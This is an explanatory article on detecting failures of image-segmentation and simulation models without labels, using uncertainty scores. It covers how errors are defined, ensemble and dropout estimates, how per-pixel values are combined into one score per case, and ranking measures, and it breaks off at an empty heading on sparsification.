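# Using case-by-case uncertainty to detect model failure without labels: testing the correlation with error and setting alarms

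## What it means for uncertainty to track error

Uncertainty-based failure detection flags a machine-learning model's probable mistakes when there are no correct answers to check its predictions against. For each prediction, the model or a program attached to it computes an uncertainty score, which should be higher when the prediction is more likely to be wrong. If the score is in fact higher for bad predictions, a high value can trigger an alarm so that a person can review the prediction before anyone acts on it. Correct answers are scarce in most settings where these models are used, because getting one means paying an expert, taking a biopsy or waiting for an event to happen, whereas the score takes only computing time.

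In radiotherapy, for example, staff need outlines of the organs around a tumour before treatment so that they can aim the beam to spare those organs. *IMPACT-Seg* (Hémon, Boussot and colleagues, 2026) describes two neural networks that outline 126 structures, from single vertebrae to the chambers of the heart, in 8 to 15 seconds on a whole-body CT scan. Staff can't draw 126 outlines by hand while a patient waits on the table, and in routine use they are unlikely to check all of the networks' outlines.

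A case is whatever someone makes a single decision about, here one outlined organ on one scan. The label, or ground truth, is the correct answer for that case, here the outline an expert would draw. Labels exist for test scans but are usually missing once the model is in use. Error is the distance between the prediction and the label, expressed as one number per case. For outlines, the usual starting point is the Dice score, which is twice the volume the two outlines share divided by the sum of their volumes. A score of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no overlap. A failure is a case whose error passes a limit fixed in advance. Hémon and colleagues count a Dice score below 0.7 as a failure.

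The uncertainty estimate is computed without the label, and confidence is the same number with its sign reversed. Hémon and colleagues got their best estimate from an ensemble, meaning several models trained for the same task. They trained five versions of each network on different selections of the data and recorded, at every point of the image, the share of the five that disagreed with the majority. If four versions label a point as liver and one labels it as stomach, the share is 0.2. They averaged this share over the outlined organ to get the uncertainty of the case. Uncertainty tracks error if, across many cases, error tends to rise with uncertainty.

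### Three claims behind one alarm

A working alarm rests on three claims, and each can fail while the others hold.

- The ranking claim: on test cases with labels, worse predictions get higher uncertainty.
- The alarm claim: some threshold on the uncertainty catches enough failures without burying the staff in false alarms.
- The transfer claim: the ranking and the threshold both keep working on new data, where there are no labels.

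Hémon and colleagues have good evidence for the ranking claim. They ran their networks on scans from collections not used in training. A random failure had higher disagreement than a random success 92 to 94% of the time, which is a failure AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94, where chance would give 0.5. On the same MRI scans, a different estimate, the spread of a single network's own probabilities, reached only 0.60 for one of the two networks. So the claim always concerns a particular estimate from a particular model. It also leaves out 75 failures of one network and 88 of the other, which got no uncertainty value because the network missed the organ altogether and there was no outline over which to average.

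The claim that uncertainty can serve as an alarm needs different numbers. Reviewing the most uncertain 20% of outlines caught 75% of one network's failures and 81% of the other's, again excluding organs missed outright. Whether a hospital can accept missing the rest depends on how a bad outline affects a patient and how many outlines staff have time to review, neither of which AUROC measures. The failure rate also matters. More than one outline in ten failed in this test. If only one in a thousand did, an alarm with the same AUROC would go off mostly on good outlines.

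It is even harder to set an alarm threshold on one kind of data and have it work on another. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) describes an experiment on 271 artificially degraded brain-tumour scans. Under severe blur, disagreement among three networks rose by about 31%, while a single network's confidence hardly changed. The AUROC for detecting errors fell only from about 0.87 to 0.86, so the ranking was largely preserved. But a disagreement threshold fixed on the clean scans would flag many more of the blurred ones, even though their tumour outlines were only slightly worse.

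*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) reports a harsher case. Noise, blur and lost resolution lowered the Dice score of the outlines from 0.764 to 0.186 and the AUROC of the uncertainty from 0.765 to 0.655. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, so the uncertainty lost about two fifths of its value. The paper presents this as notable resilience because the AUROC fell by 14% and the Dice score by 75%, but the 14% is measured from zero and understates the loss. A much milder version of the same damage had already lowered the AUROC to 0.648.

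All this evidence comes from scans with labels. The detector runs without labels, but validating it requires them. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction. None of the detectors it compares relies on the expert outlines of the test scans, which are used only to score the detectors. A hospital could still set a threshold without labels, for instance by sending the most uncertain fifth of its outlines for review. It would then know how much work the alarm creates, but not how many failures it catches. A promise such as "at most 5% of the accepted outlines are failures" requires labelled cases, and it holds only as far as those cases resemble the ones in use.

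### Ranking and calibration

A model is calibrated when its stated uncertainty matches the error rate among the cases that share it. For example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. An alarm needs a different property.

Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 cases and outputs a confidence of 90% every time. It is perfectly calibrated on average, but the 100 failures get the same score as the 900 successes, so any threshold flags either every case or none, and the failure AUROC is 0.5. Now suppose another model outputs 99% on every correct case and 98% on every wrong one. Its confidence in the wrong answers is far too high, yet a threshold between the two values catches every failure with no false alarms. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, use hypothetical classifiers like these to argue that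 calibration and the ability to separate failures from successes are independent requirements, and that a score can meet either without the other.

Zenk and colleagues show the same gap in a real detector, tested on lung scans of Covid-19 patients. They used the overlap between the outlines of five networks as a confidence score, and in the example they illustrate, that score was far from the true Dice. They did not count this as a defect, because detection needs only a monotonic relation, in which outlines with lower true overlap also get lower scores. They treat calibration as a desirable secondary goal.

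Calibration matters when someone uses the number itself. A doctor who weighs a stated 30% risk against the cost of another scan needs the 30% to be right. Estimating a model's overall accuracy from its average confidence also requires calibration. An alarm can work without it, as long as uncertainty tends to be higher on the cases the model gets wrong and someone has tested the cut-off.

### Failures and unusual inputs

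Many detectors proposed for catching failures measure how much an input differs from the training data, which is called out-of-distribution detection. The approach rests on the reasonable assumption that models do worse on unfamiliar material. But as Zenk and colleagues point out, when a network is first used at a new hospital, every scan is unfamiliar, and only some of the outlines may be failures. An alarm for unusual inputs would go off for every scan, including those the network outlined well.

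In *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection*, Joham, Guglielmo and colleagues (2026) trained networks to outline the prostate on scans from one site and applied them at five others. The mean Dice was 0.93 at the training site and 0.89, 0.86, 0.68, 0.63 and 0.18 at the others. The sites with the highest and lowest of those five means both used an endorectal coil, a receiver placed inside the body, which the training site had not used. The networks therefore performed almost normally at one site and very poorly at another, even though the scans from both differed visibly from the training scans.

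The same experiments show why the distinction affects design. Scores built from whole-image features captured how a site's images look but ranked cases within a site poorly. When Joham and colleagues drew the predicted outline onto the image and kept only the features that overlapped it, the distance from a perfect ranking within prostate sites fell from 7.3 to 3.0 on their scale. Pooling all the sites into one list made some whole-image scores look better, because the ranking then also reflected how well they placed hard sites above easy ones. That helps someone decide which hospital to worry about, but does little to help a hospital's staff decide which of today's outlines to redraw.

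Zenk and colleagues found that one method ranked first at spotting unfamiliar scans on most of their datasets but was not among the best at finding bad outlines. The method measures how far a scan's features inside the network lie from those of the training scans.

Models also fail on familiar input. In the same study's kidney-tumour data, the test scans came from the same source as the training scans, yet in one example the networks of an ensemble agreed on a wrong region, with errors that included an additional kidney. Because the networks agreed, uncertainty was low and would not trigger an alarm. An uncertainty threshold cannot catch such a confident error unless it is set so low that it flags nearly every case.

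Unusual inputs and wrong answers coincide in one situation, when the input belongs to none of the classes the classifier can choose from. Jaeger and colleagues imagine a classifier that can answer only "ape" or "bear". If the photograph shows a house number, either answer is wrong, so detecting the unusual input also detects the failure. They object to treating this situation as the general one. Tests built on it reward a detector for accepting familiar inputs, including those the classifier gets wrong.

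### Two kinds of uncertainty

The usual explanation for why uncertainty should track error divides uncertainty into two types. *JUCAL* (2026) describes aleatoric uncertainty as randomness in the process that generates the data, such as noisy labels or overlapping classes. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge about that process, and it should shrink as training data accumulate. If breathing blurs an organ boundary in a scan, the resulting uncertainty is aleatoric. More scans with the same blur would not reduce it, though an extra measurement, such as a second type of scan, might. Uncertainty about an anatomy that never appeared in the training set is epistemic.

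Either kind of uncertainty can accompany an error. A network may misplace the blurred boundary because the image does not show exactly where it lies, in which case even the label is partly a matter of judgement. In the study by Hémon and colleagues, two human observers independently outlined the stomach and bowel on ten treatment scans, and their outlines agreed with a Dice score of only 0.847. A network that matched one observer exactly would still show an error against the other. With the unfamiliar anatomy, the network may be wrong even when the image is clear. In both situations the network may also be right, because uncertainty describes only the chance of an error.

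For an ensemble there is a standard way to compute the split. It uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, which equals 0 for certainty and 1 bit for an even choice between two answers. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the members' averaged prediction. The aleatoric part is the average of the members' separate entropies, and the epistemic part is what remains:

epistemic = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

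If two models both assign a 50% chance to a tumour, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, each model's own entropy is 1 bit, and the epistemic part is 0. If one model assigns 100% and the other 0%, the average is still 50% and the total is still 1 bit, but each model's own entropy is 0, so the epistemic part is 1 bit.

The concepts are less clear than the arithmetic. *Position* (2025) bases its critique of these definitions on a case like the last one. Epistemic uncertainty there is at its maximum if defined as disagreement, but close to zero if defined by how many candidate models remain plausible, because learning has already eliminated all but two. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) likewise finds that "aleatoric" and "epistemic" each refer to several conflicting quantities.

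Jaeger and colleagues tested whether the division between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty helps in practice. If it did, the average-entropy measure should do better on familiar data and the disagreement measure on inputs from unknown classes. The first expectation was broadly correct, but the second was not. Someone choosing an estimate for an alarm therefore learns much more from how it ranks labelled failures than from whether it is called "epistemic" or "aleatoric".

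### Where the idea comes from

The option of declining to decide dates back to a 1957 paper by Chow on character recognition, according to Jaeger and colleagues. Weather forecasters came to the problem because they wanted to know in advance whether their models would do well or badly on a given day. Tennekes, Baede and Opsteegh (1986) named the problem at a European workshop in *Forecasting forecast skill*, and Wobus and Kalnay (1993), in *Two Years of Operational Prediction of Forecast Skill at NMC*, quote the maxim that came out of that work: "no forecast is complete without a forecast of the skill".

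In 1987 Kalnay and Dalcher started forecasts from five different estimates of the current weather and measured how far they drifted apart. The spread predicted the quality of individual forecasts very well within a region, but rather poorly for the Northern Hemisphere as a whole, which combined regions with good and bad forecasts. From 1990 the US National Meteorological Center ran a real-time system on this principle, using forecasts from other countries' weather centres as its ensemble. Whitaker and Loughe (1998) explain in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill* that even a perfect ensemble need not show a high correlation between spread and error.

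*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2017) is the standard starting point for neural networks that classify images. It uses the softmax confidence, the largest of the probabilities that a classifier assigns to the possible answers, to detect both misclassified images and unusual inputs.

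## Defining the error and getting one uncertainty value per case

An image classifier of the kind Hendrycks and Gimpel studied gives one answer per image, which is either right or wrong, and its softmax confidence is already a single number. A model that outlines an organ makes a separate prediction for every pixel, or for every voxel in a 3D scan. To correlate uncertainty with error across scans, researchers must first choose how to score the error, how to estimate the uncertainty, and how to combine the pixel uncertainties into one number per scan. Each choice can raise or lower the correlation even if the model stays the same.

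### Scoring the error

The usual error for an outline is 1 − Dice, where Dice is twice the shared volume divided by the sum of the two volumes. If a cube 10 voxels wide is shifted sideways by one voxel, the original and shifted cubes share 900 of their 1,000 voxels, so Dice is 0.9 and the error is 0.1. The same shift of a cube 50 voxels wide gives an error of only 0.02. A given displacement therefore produces a larger error in a smaller structure, and some of the variation in error between cases comes from differences in size.

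Dice also has a floor, because the score is 0 whenever two outlines do not overlap, whether the prediction lies one centimetre from the organ or ten. An uncertainty estimate that correctly ranks the farther outline as worse therefore does not improve its correlation with error. Scores with a tolerance create the same problem among good outlines. Normalised surface distance, despite its name, is the share of the surface that lies within a set distance of the reference. With a tolerance of 2 mm, an outline that is 0.5 mm off everywhere and one that is 1.5 mm off both get a perfect score. If most test cases fall within the tolerance, those cases all have the same error, and differences in uncertainty between them weaken the correlation.

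Zenk and colleagues tested whether the choice of error measure changes which detector performs best. When they repeated their comparison with normalised surface distance instead of Dice, the ranking of the methods hardly changed. The exception was the Covid lung data, where the method that measures distance from the training features sometimes ranked first.

For numerical outputs, the error is the difference between two numbers, but its scale still matters. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues, 2026) tested networks that replace slow engineering simulations, such as those of airflow over a car. It reported the error in drag relative to the true drag, but left out lift because some cars have a true lift close to zero, which makes the relative error unstable. A few such cases could dominate the correlation between uncertainty and error.

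A failure limit turns any of these errors into a yes-or-no label. With a limit of 0.7, Dice scores of 0 and 0.69 both count as failures, while 0.71 and 0.99 both count as successes. Zenk and colleagues recommend keeping the continuous error unless the application has a natural limit.

Researchers set the limit for a failed outline in different ways. Jungo, Balsiger and Reyes (2020), in *Analyzing the Quality and Challenges of Uncertainty Estimations for Brain Tumor Segmentation*, used the average Dice between human raters for each tumour region as the limit, taking it from an older dataset because theirs had no repeated outlines. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026) counts an outline as failed if its Dice is below 0.82 or its surface strays more than 2.5 mm from the reference, so an outline with a long spur can fail despite good overlap.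 Le, Tran and Le (2026), in *Counterfactual Context Auditing for Glioma Segmentation Failure Detection Across MRI Datasets*, labelled the worst 20% of outlines in each test setting as failures. This guarantees enough failures to count, but an outline that fails in one setting might pass in another where the outlines are worse overall.

The limit also changes how hard the task is. *Cross-Model Agreement as a Deployment-Time Reliability Signal for Automatic Polyp Segmentation* (2026) describes tests with limits from 0.30 to 0.70. Low limits pick out mainly severe failures, while higher ones add mediocre outlines, which are harder to tell from successes. Failure AUROCs measured with different limits are therefore hard to compare.

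### Estimating the uncertainty

A segmentation network computes a score z for every class at every pixel. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

The simplest uncertainty estimate is 1 minus the largest probability. Entropy uses all of them, and dividing by the logarithm of the number of classes C keeps it between 0 and 1:

H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c / log C

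With two classes, a probability of 50% gives an entropy of 1, 90% gives 0.47 and 99% gives 0.08. Both estimates need almost no extra computation because the network has already produced the probabilities. They identify pixels where the probability is divided between classes, typically along a blurred edge, but miss any pixel where the network assigns 99% to the wrong class.

Several other methods produce a set of predictions for the same input and measure how much they vary. *Uncertainty Quantification in Medical Image Segmentation* (Ziaee and Ovens, 2026) gives the common formula. For S predictions y_s, the mean is ŷ = (1/S) Σ y_s and the variance is (1/S) Σ y_s² − ŷ². If four of five predictions are 1 and the fifth is 0, the mean is 0.8 and the variance is 0.16. The methods differ in how they generate the predictions.

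Dropout switches off random units in a network at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on after training, so each pass over a scan gives a slightly different outline. It needs one trained network but many passes. Zenk and colleagues mostly used 10, while Tangsali and colleagues used 20 or 32. Too few passes make the uncertainty estimate noisy. In one airflow case, the correlation between local uncertainty and local error rose from 0.57 with 5 passes to 0.66 with 40. The placement and rate of dropout also matter. When Jungo and colleagues replaced light dropout in every layer with heavy dropout in selected layers, the Dice score for the tumour core fell from 0.765 to 0.716. The variation between passes comes from the random switching and involves no comparison with the training data, so it does not necessarily rise on an unfamiliar input.

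An ensemble of five requires five training runs, five stored models and five passes per case. Disagreement between its members reveals errors that depend on the accidents of training, such as the random starting point, but not errors that every member learned from the same data. Small ensembles also give only a rough estimate of this disagreement. Under idealised assumptions, Tangsali and colleagues put the standard error of the spread at about 35% of its value for 5 members and 16% for 20 dropout passes. Ensembles still tend to do slightly better than other methods. Jungo and colleagues compared twelve variants on 160 patients, and the ensemble had the best overall results, though most of the differences were small.

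Test-time augmentation alters the input instead of the network. The program mirrors the scan or adds noise, outlines each altered copy, reverses any mirroring and compares the outlines. This works with a trained network and needs one pass per copy. It can reveal when an outline depends on details that shouldn't matter, but it misses errors that are the same in every outline.

Le and colleagues made the alteration inside the network. They replaced the average and spread of each internal feature, which carry information about the scanner and hospital, with values from four training scans. The more the outline changed, the more suspect it was. When they also trained the network to ignore such changes, its outlines did not improve and the detector got worse, presumably because the training had removed the sensitivity the detector relied on.

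A network can also learn to output a variance σ² alongside its prediction. For numerical outputs, training typically minimises

½ log(2πσ²) + e² / (2σ²)

where e is the error. The second term penalises a small variance when the error is large, and the first penalises a large variance everywhere. For a known error the minimum is at σ² = e². The network has to compute σ² from the input alone, however, so what it learns is the typical squared error for inputs of that kind. The cost is one extra output and no extra passes. A learned variance can flag the sort of input on which the model often erred in training, but nothing in the training makes it reliable on a new sort.

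The results for this method conflict. In the brain-tumour study by Jungo and colleagues, it did by far the worst. The overlap between uncertain voxels and wrong voxels was 0.001 for the whole tumour, against 0.427 for ordinary entropy. Tangsali and colleagues combined a learned variance with a Gaussian process, which bases uncertainty on how far an input's features lie from a set of reference points. For cars resembling the training set, adding the learned variance raised the local correlation with error from 0.61 to 0.73. The classification version used in the brain-tumour study adds random noise to the scores before the softmax step, and this difference in implementation may explain part of the gap. The car simulations contain no random noise, so the learned variance there captured what the network routinely gets wrong, even though such variance is usually called aleatoric.

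*U-SEG* (2026) compares uncertainty measures across several kinds of segmentation and finds none clearly best overall. Entropy was best for detecting failures in one kind of task, while the epistemic part of the entropy was best for spotting unfamiliar images.

### An independent checker

All the uncertainty estimates so far come from the model being checked or from close copies of it. Zaffino, Raggio and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Closing the Loop in Image-to-Image Conversion in Radiotherapy*, study synthetic CT, an artificial CT image that a network generates from another type of scan so that staff can calculate the radiation dose. The error is the average absolute difference from a real CT, in Hounsfield units, the brightness scale of CT images. They argue that using the same algorithm to estimate uncertainty is a mistake, because if the conversion fails, the estimate may fail with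 it. They add that a system can be completely wrong and completely certain. They conclude that a separate tool should predict the error itself.

Their checker takes only a slice of the synthetic CT as input. One network assigns the slice to one of four error ranges, and a second network, trained for that range, predicts the error. The median gap between predicted and true error was 6 Hounsfield units for images made from MRI and 4 for images made from cone-beam CT, a lower-quality scan taken at the treatment machine.

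Certainty does not guarantee accuracy, but uncertainty can still be used for an alarm if errors are more common among uncertain cases, and dropout or an ensemble may achieve that. A predicted error is also computed without the label, so it has to pass the same test. A small median gap between predicted and actual error is not enough, because if most slices had similar errors, always predicting the average would also give a small gap but would be useless as an alarm.

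The checker is also only partly independent of the model. It has its own weights, but it must learn from labelled cases, which usually come from the same source as the model's training data. Zaffino and colleagues trained and tested their checker on 60 sets of patient scans from one centre and left other institutions and conversion methods to future work. A checker trained on both image types did significantly worse than checkers trained on one, which suggests that such tools are sensitive to the type of image. If a patient's anatomy is unlike the cases used to train the converter, it may also be unlike those used to train the checker.

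Zenk and colleagues tested this kind of method on shifted data by training a network to predict the Dice score from a scan and its outline. Good segmentation networks produce few bad outlines to learn from, so the researchers also shifted some outlines artificially. The Dice predictor often ranked third among the detectors but fell well behind on the prostate and Covid scans. The prostate training set had only 26 scans, and both datasets included scans from other institutions. Jungo and colleagues trained separate networks to predict which voxels were wrong, and these did about as well as the original network's entropy.

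Other checkers use different targets. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026) describes networks trained to predict the probability that the original model assigned to the correct class. In the polyp study, a referee network outlines the same image, and the checker compares its outline with the main network's. The referee can be trained without examples of bad outlines, but it can still make the same mistakes as the main network.

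### From a map of pixels to one number

Most of these methods give every pixel its own uncertainty, and the simplest way to get one value per case is to average over pixels. This average tends to rise with object size, because uncertainty is concentrated along the edges of objects, where even experts disagree by a pixel or two, and larger objects have longer edges.

Averaging uncertainty over the whole image can make a large object look more uncertain than a small one, even when its edge is no more doubtful. Suppose a 100 by 100 pixel image contains a square, with an uncertainty of 0.5 at each edge pixel and 0 everywhere else. A square 10 pixels wide has 36 edge pixels, so the mean is 0.0018. A square 40 pixels wide has 156, so the mean is 0.0078, more than four times as high. Yet a one-pixel shift produces a smaller Dice error for the larger square, so the mean can rank cases in the wrong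 order. Jungo and colleagues observed this for one tumour region, where the mean's AUROC for detecting failures fell below 0.5. For the other regions, it was close to chance.

Averaging only inside the object reverses the bias. The small square has a mean uncertainty of 0.18 and the large one 0.049, because edge pixels make up more of a small object. Small objects also tend to have lower Dice scores, so part of the correlation between uncertainty and error may reflect size alone.

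Other summaries ignore a band around the edge, use only the most uncertain patch, or average the pixels above a threshold. Averaging above a threshold can lower the score even when every pixel becomes more uncertain. With a threshold of 0.5 and two pixels at 0.8 and 0.4, only the first counts and the score is 0.8. If both rise by 0.15, the second also counts and the score drops to 0.75. In *Better than Average*, Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues (2026) compared such summaries on ten datasets, including street scenes and medical images. The mean over the whole image ranked last for failure detection. The best summary overall averaged the most uncertain pixels, using the same number of pixels as the predicted object contained, but it was not the best on every dataset.

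Pairwise Dice compares the finished outlines from the members of an ensemble instead of using the pixel map, so doubt along an edge counts only if it moves an outline. It computes the Dice score between every pair of outlines and averages the results. Five members give ten pairs. A high average means agreement, so the uncertainty is 1 minus the average. If two members place the small square one pixel apart, their Dice is 0.9, and for the large square it is 0.975. Size still affects the score, but in the same direction and by the same amount as it affects the error.

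Zenk and colleagues compared this with the alternatives on five public 3D datasets. They trained heart networks on scans from one manufacturer and tested them on scans from four. The prostate and Covid tests included scans from other institutions, and the brain-tumour test had a larger share of low-grade tumours than the training data. The kidney-tumour test had no deliberate shift but enough hard cases. They repeated every experiment with five different training splits. The table gives the rank correlation between uncertainty and error across test scans, where 1 means the scans rank in the same order on both and 0 means no relation.

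| Method | Brain tumour | Covid | Heart | Kidney tumour | Prostate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, mean entropy | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.53 | −0.02 | 0.70 |
| Single network, distance from training features | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.39 |
| Ensemble, mean entropy | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| Ensemble, trained summary of five simple features | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
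| Ensemble, separate network predicting Dice | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Dropout, pairwise Dice | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Ensemble, pairwise Dice | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

The most striking result is in the kidney column, where the same kind of ensemble's uncertainty had no correlation with error when measured by mean entropy, but a correlation of 0.75 when measured by pairwise Dice. Leaving out the edges raised the entropy correlation only to 0.06. Someone who had tested only mean entropy would have concluded that the ensemble's uncertainty was worthless. Zenk and colleagues used kidney tumours to illustrate an ensemble agreeing on a wrong region, which is an argument for an independent checker. Yet the separate network still ranked the kidney scans less well than pairwise Dice did.

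The main measure was the average error of the accepted scans over all possible thresholds. The ensemble with pairwise Dice had the lowest average on all five datasets. For kidney tumours, its average was 0.084, compared with 0.161 for a single network with mean entropy. Some of that gain comes from the ensemble's better outlines rather than from better ranking.

Le and colleagues later challenged the need for several networks. They trained on brain scans from each of two datasets and tested on both, which gave four settings. Disagreement among three networks detected failures with a mean AUROC of 0.872. Their single-network method, which swaps the internal feature statistics, reached 0.873, and combining it with entropy gave 0.891. A version that used statistics from one training scan took 0.72 seconds per case, compared with 1.06 for the three networks. The lead is uncertain because they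 chose the combination on the same data, and the three networks did slightly better on the largest test set of 357 scans. Their method also compares finished outlines by Dice, so the results support the lesson about summarising and cast doubt only on whether the outlines must come from an ensemble.

Empty outlines need a separate rule. Le and colleagues count two empty outlines as a perfect match, so networks that all miss a tumour would appear fully confident. Every image in the polyp benchmark contains a polyp, so an empty outline is always a failure and a simple check can catch it. The same check works for any organ that every patient has, but not for a tumour that may be absent.

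Comparing finished results also makes sense for numerical outputs. An engineer who needs the drag of a car can compute it from each ensemble member's complete airflow and take the spread. The alternative is to add up the uncertainties at all points on the surface as if they were independent. Tangsali and colleagues tried both. For the ensemble, the first method gave a spread 15 to 22 times larger, because errors at neighbouring points do not cancel out. Neither method ranked the cars consistently by their error in drag. Tangsali and colleagues point out that if the network misjudges the drag of every car by the same amount, no uncertainty score can rank that part of the error.

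### Inside one image and across cases

"Uncertainty correlates with error" can mean that uncertain pixels are wrong more often than other pixels in the same image, or that uncertain images have worse outlines than other images. The first correlation would help a person correct an outline, but an alarm depends on the second. Neither implies the other. An uncertainty map could correctly mark every wrong pixel and still have the same average on good and bad scans, while another could be uniform within each scan but higher on the bad ones.

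*An Empirical Study on Variance-based MC Dropout Uncertainty–Error Correlation* (Saumya B, 2025) measured how uncertainty correlates with error across the pixels of an image, using 3,064 brain MRI slices from 233 patients. Uncertainty was the variance over 50 dropout passes. The Pearson correlation was 0.30 to 0.38 and the rank correlation was 0.11 to 0.12. Along the tumour boundary, both were close to zero. Saumya B concludes that this variance gives limited help in locating errors.

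The rank correlation of 0.11 to 0.12 is close to the highest value possible here, because each pixel is either right or wrong and very few are wrong. Even if the uncertainty ranked every wrong pixel above every correct one, the rank correlation would be only √(3q(1 − q)), where q is the share of pixels that are wrong. Tumour pixels made up about 1.7% of the training images, and the network's precision and recall imply that roughly 0.6% of all pixels were wrong, so the maximum is about 0.13. The result at the boundary is a more serious problem than this low correlation, because errors are much more common there. The variance seems to have separated the tumour region from the easy background without showing which edge pixels were wrong. These results don't show whether it would rank whole images well.

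Tangsali and colleagues report results within each car and across whole cars separately. They trained on cars with one rear shape and tested on 100 cars of each of three shapes. Within a car, the rank correlation between uncertainty and error over the surface was 0.55 to 0.73. To test whole cars, they removed them in order of uncertainty and compared the error of the remaining cars with the error under the best possible removal order. They describe the benefit of removing cars by uncertainty as modest.

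The ranking of the methods can also differ between levels. On estate cars, the Gaussian process had the highest correlation within a car, 0.71 compared with about 0.56 for dropout and the ensemble. But its ordering of the cars was the worst, at a distance of 0.037 from the ideal, compared with 0.025 for dropout and 0.023 for the ensemble. With 100 cars, these differences are uncertain, but they give no reason to choose an alarm by its performance within images.

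The gap is clearer in their crash simulations. Across all points of the car body and all moments in seven test crashes, dropout uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.35 with error. In two of the seven, the car's rebound dominated the motion, and the error was 1.77 times that of the other five but the average uncertainty was only 0.89 times theirs. An alarm based on average uncertainty would therefore have tended to flag the crashes with lower error.

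## Measuring how well uncertainty ranks errors

Once every case has one error and one uncertainty value, researchers need a measure of how well the two agree. At least six are in common use, and the choice of measure can change which method ranks best. The ten invented cases below show why. They are sorted from lowest to highest uncertainty, and an error of 0.20 or more counts as a failure. The last four columns describe what happens if staff accept the case in that row and all those above it, and review the rest.

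| Case | Uncertainty | Error | Failure | Mean error of accepted cases | Lowest possible mean error for that many cases | Failure rate among accepted cases | Accepted failures as a share of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | no | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.08 | no | 0.065 | 0.045 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.04 | no | 0.057 | 0.050 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.30 | yes | 0.118 | 0.055 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
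| 5 | 0.5 | 0.07 | no | 0.108 | 0.060 | 0.20 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.10 | no | 0.107 | 0.067 | 0.17 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 0.06 | no | 0.100 | 0.074 | 0.14 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.12 | no | 0.103 | 0.096 | 0.13 | 0.1 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.25 | yes | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.22 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.40 | yes | 0.147 | 0.147 | 0.30 | 0.3 |

Flagging the three most uncertain cases catches the failures in cases 9 and 10 and raises one false alarm, on case 8. It misses the failure in case 4, where the model's uncertainty was low.

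### Pearson and Spearman correlation

Pearson correlation measures how close the cases lie to a straight line on a plot of error against uncertainty. For uncertainties u and errors e, with means ū and ē, it is

r = Σ(u − ū)(e − ē) / √[Σ(u − ū)² × Σ(e − ē)²]

The Pearson correlation for the ten cases is 0.60. It depends on the spacing of the uncertainty values as well as their order. If case 10 had an uncertainty of 5.0 instead of 1.0, the correlation would rise to 0.75, although an alarm on the three most uncertain cases would still flag the same ones. A single case can also change the correlation substantially. Without case 10, it falls to 0.37. Pearson is useful for predicting the size of an error from the uncertainty with a straight-line formula, but an alarm requires only the order of the uncertainty values.

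Spearman correlation uses only the order. It ranks the cases once by uncertainty and once by error, and takes the difference d between the two ranks of each case. Without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Case 4 ranks fourth on uncertainty and ninth on error, so its d² is 25. The ten values of d² add up to 58, which gives a Spearman correlation of 1 − 348/990 = 0.65. Rescaling the uncertainty doesn't change the correlation as long as the order stays the same.

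Spearman correlation ignores the size of the errors. Case 7 contributes 16 of the 58 in the sum of squared rank differences, because it ranks seventh on uncertainty and third on error. But seven of the ten errors lie between 0.04 and 0.12, and their order hardly matters for an alarm.

Zenk and colleagues illustrate the problem with four cases whose errors are 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.72, ranked perfectly by uncertainty. Swapping the first two in the ranking makes the case with an error of 0.5 the most trusted, while swapping the last two only exchanges cases with nearly equal errors. Spearman correlation falls from 1 to 0.8 either way. With evenly spaced uncertainties, Pearson correlation falls from 0.92 to 0.57 after the first swap but only to 0.91 after the second. Zenk and colleagues expect the problem when most cases have similar, low errors and a few have larger, more varied ones. This is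 normal for a good model, so Spearman correlation can largely reflect the order of low-error cases that nobody needs to review.

### Failure AUROC

Failure AUROC is the fraction of failure-success pairs in which the failure has the higher uncertainty, with a tie counting as half. The table has 3 failures and 7 successes, which make 21 pairs. Among the failures, case 4 is more uncertain than three of the successes, and cases 9 and 10 are each more uncertain than all seven. The AUROC is (3 + 7 + 7)/21 = 17/21, or 0.81.

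Failure AUROC measures whether uncertainty separates failures from successes, which is the basic requirement for an alarm. It doesn't account for how bad each failure is or how many failures the model makes, so it can rise when the model gets worse. For example, if a change to the model turns case 8 into a failure as well, failure AUROC rises from 0.81 to 0.88 because the new failure is easy to detect.

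Jaeger and colleagues argued against comparing methods by failure AUROC alone. Some methods for estimating uncertainty change the model itself, for instance by adding dropout or altering the training objective, so each is scored on a different set of failures. A method that makes the model less accurate may get a higher AUROC because the errors it adds are easy to detect. Reporting accuracy alongside AUROC exposes this problem, but readers must still decide how much accuracy to give up for a better AUROC.

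### Sparsification and AUSE

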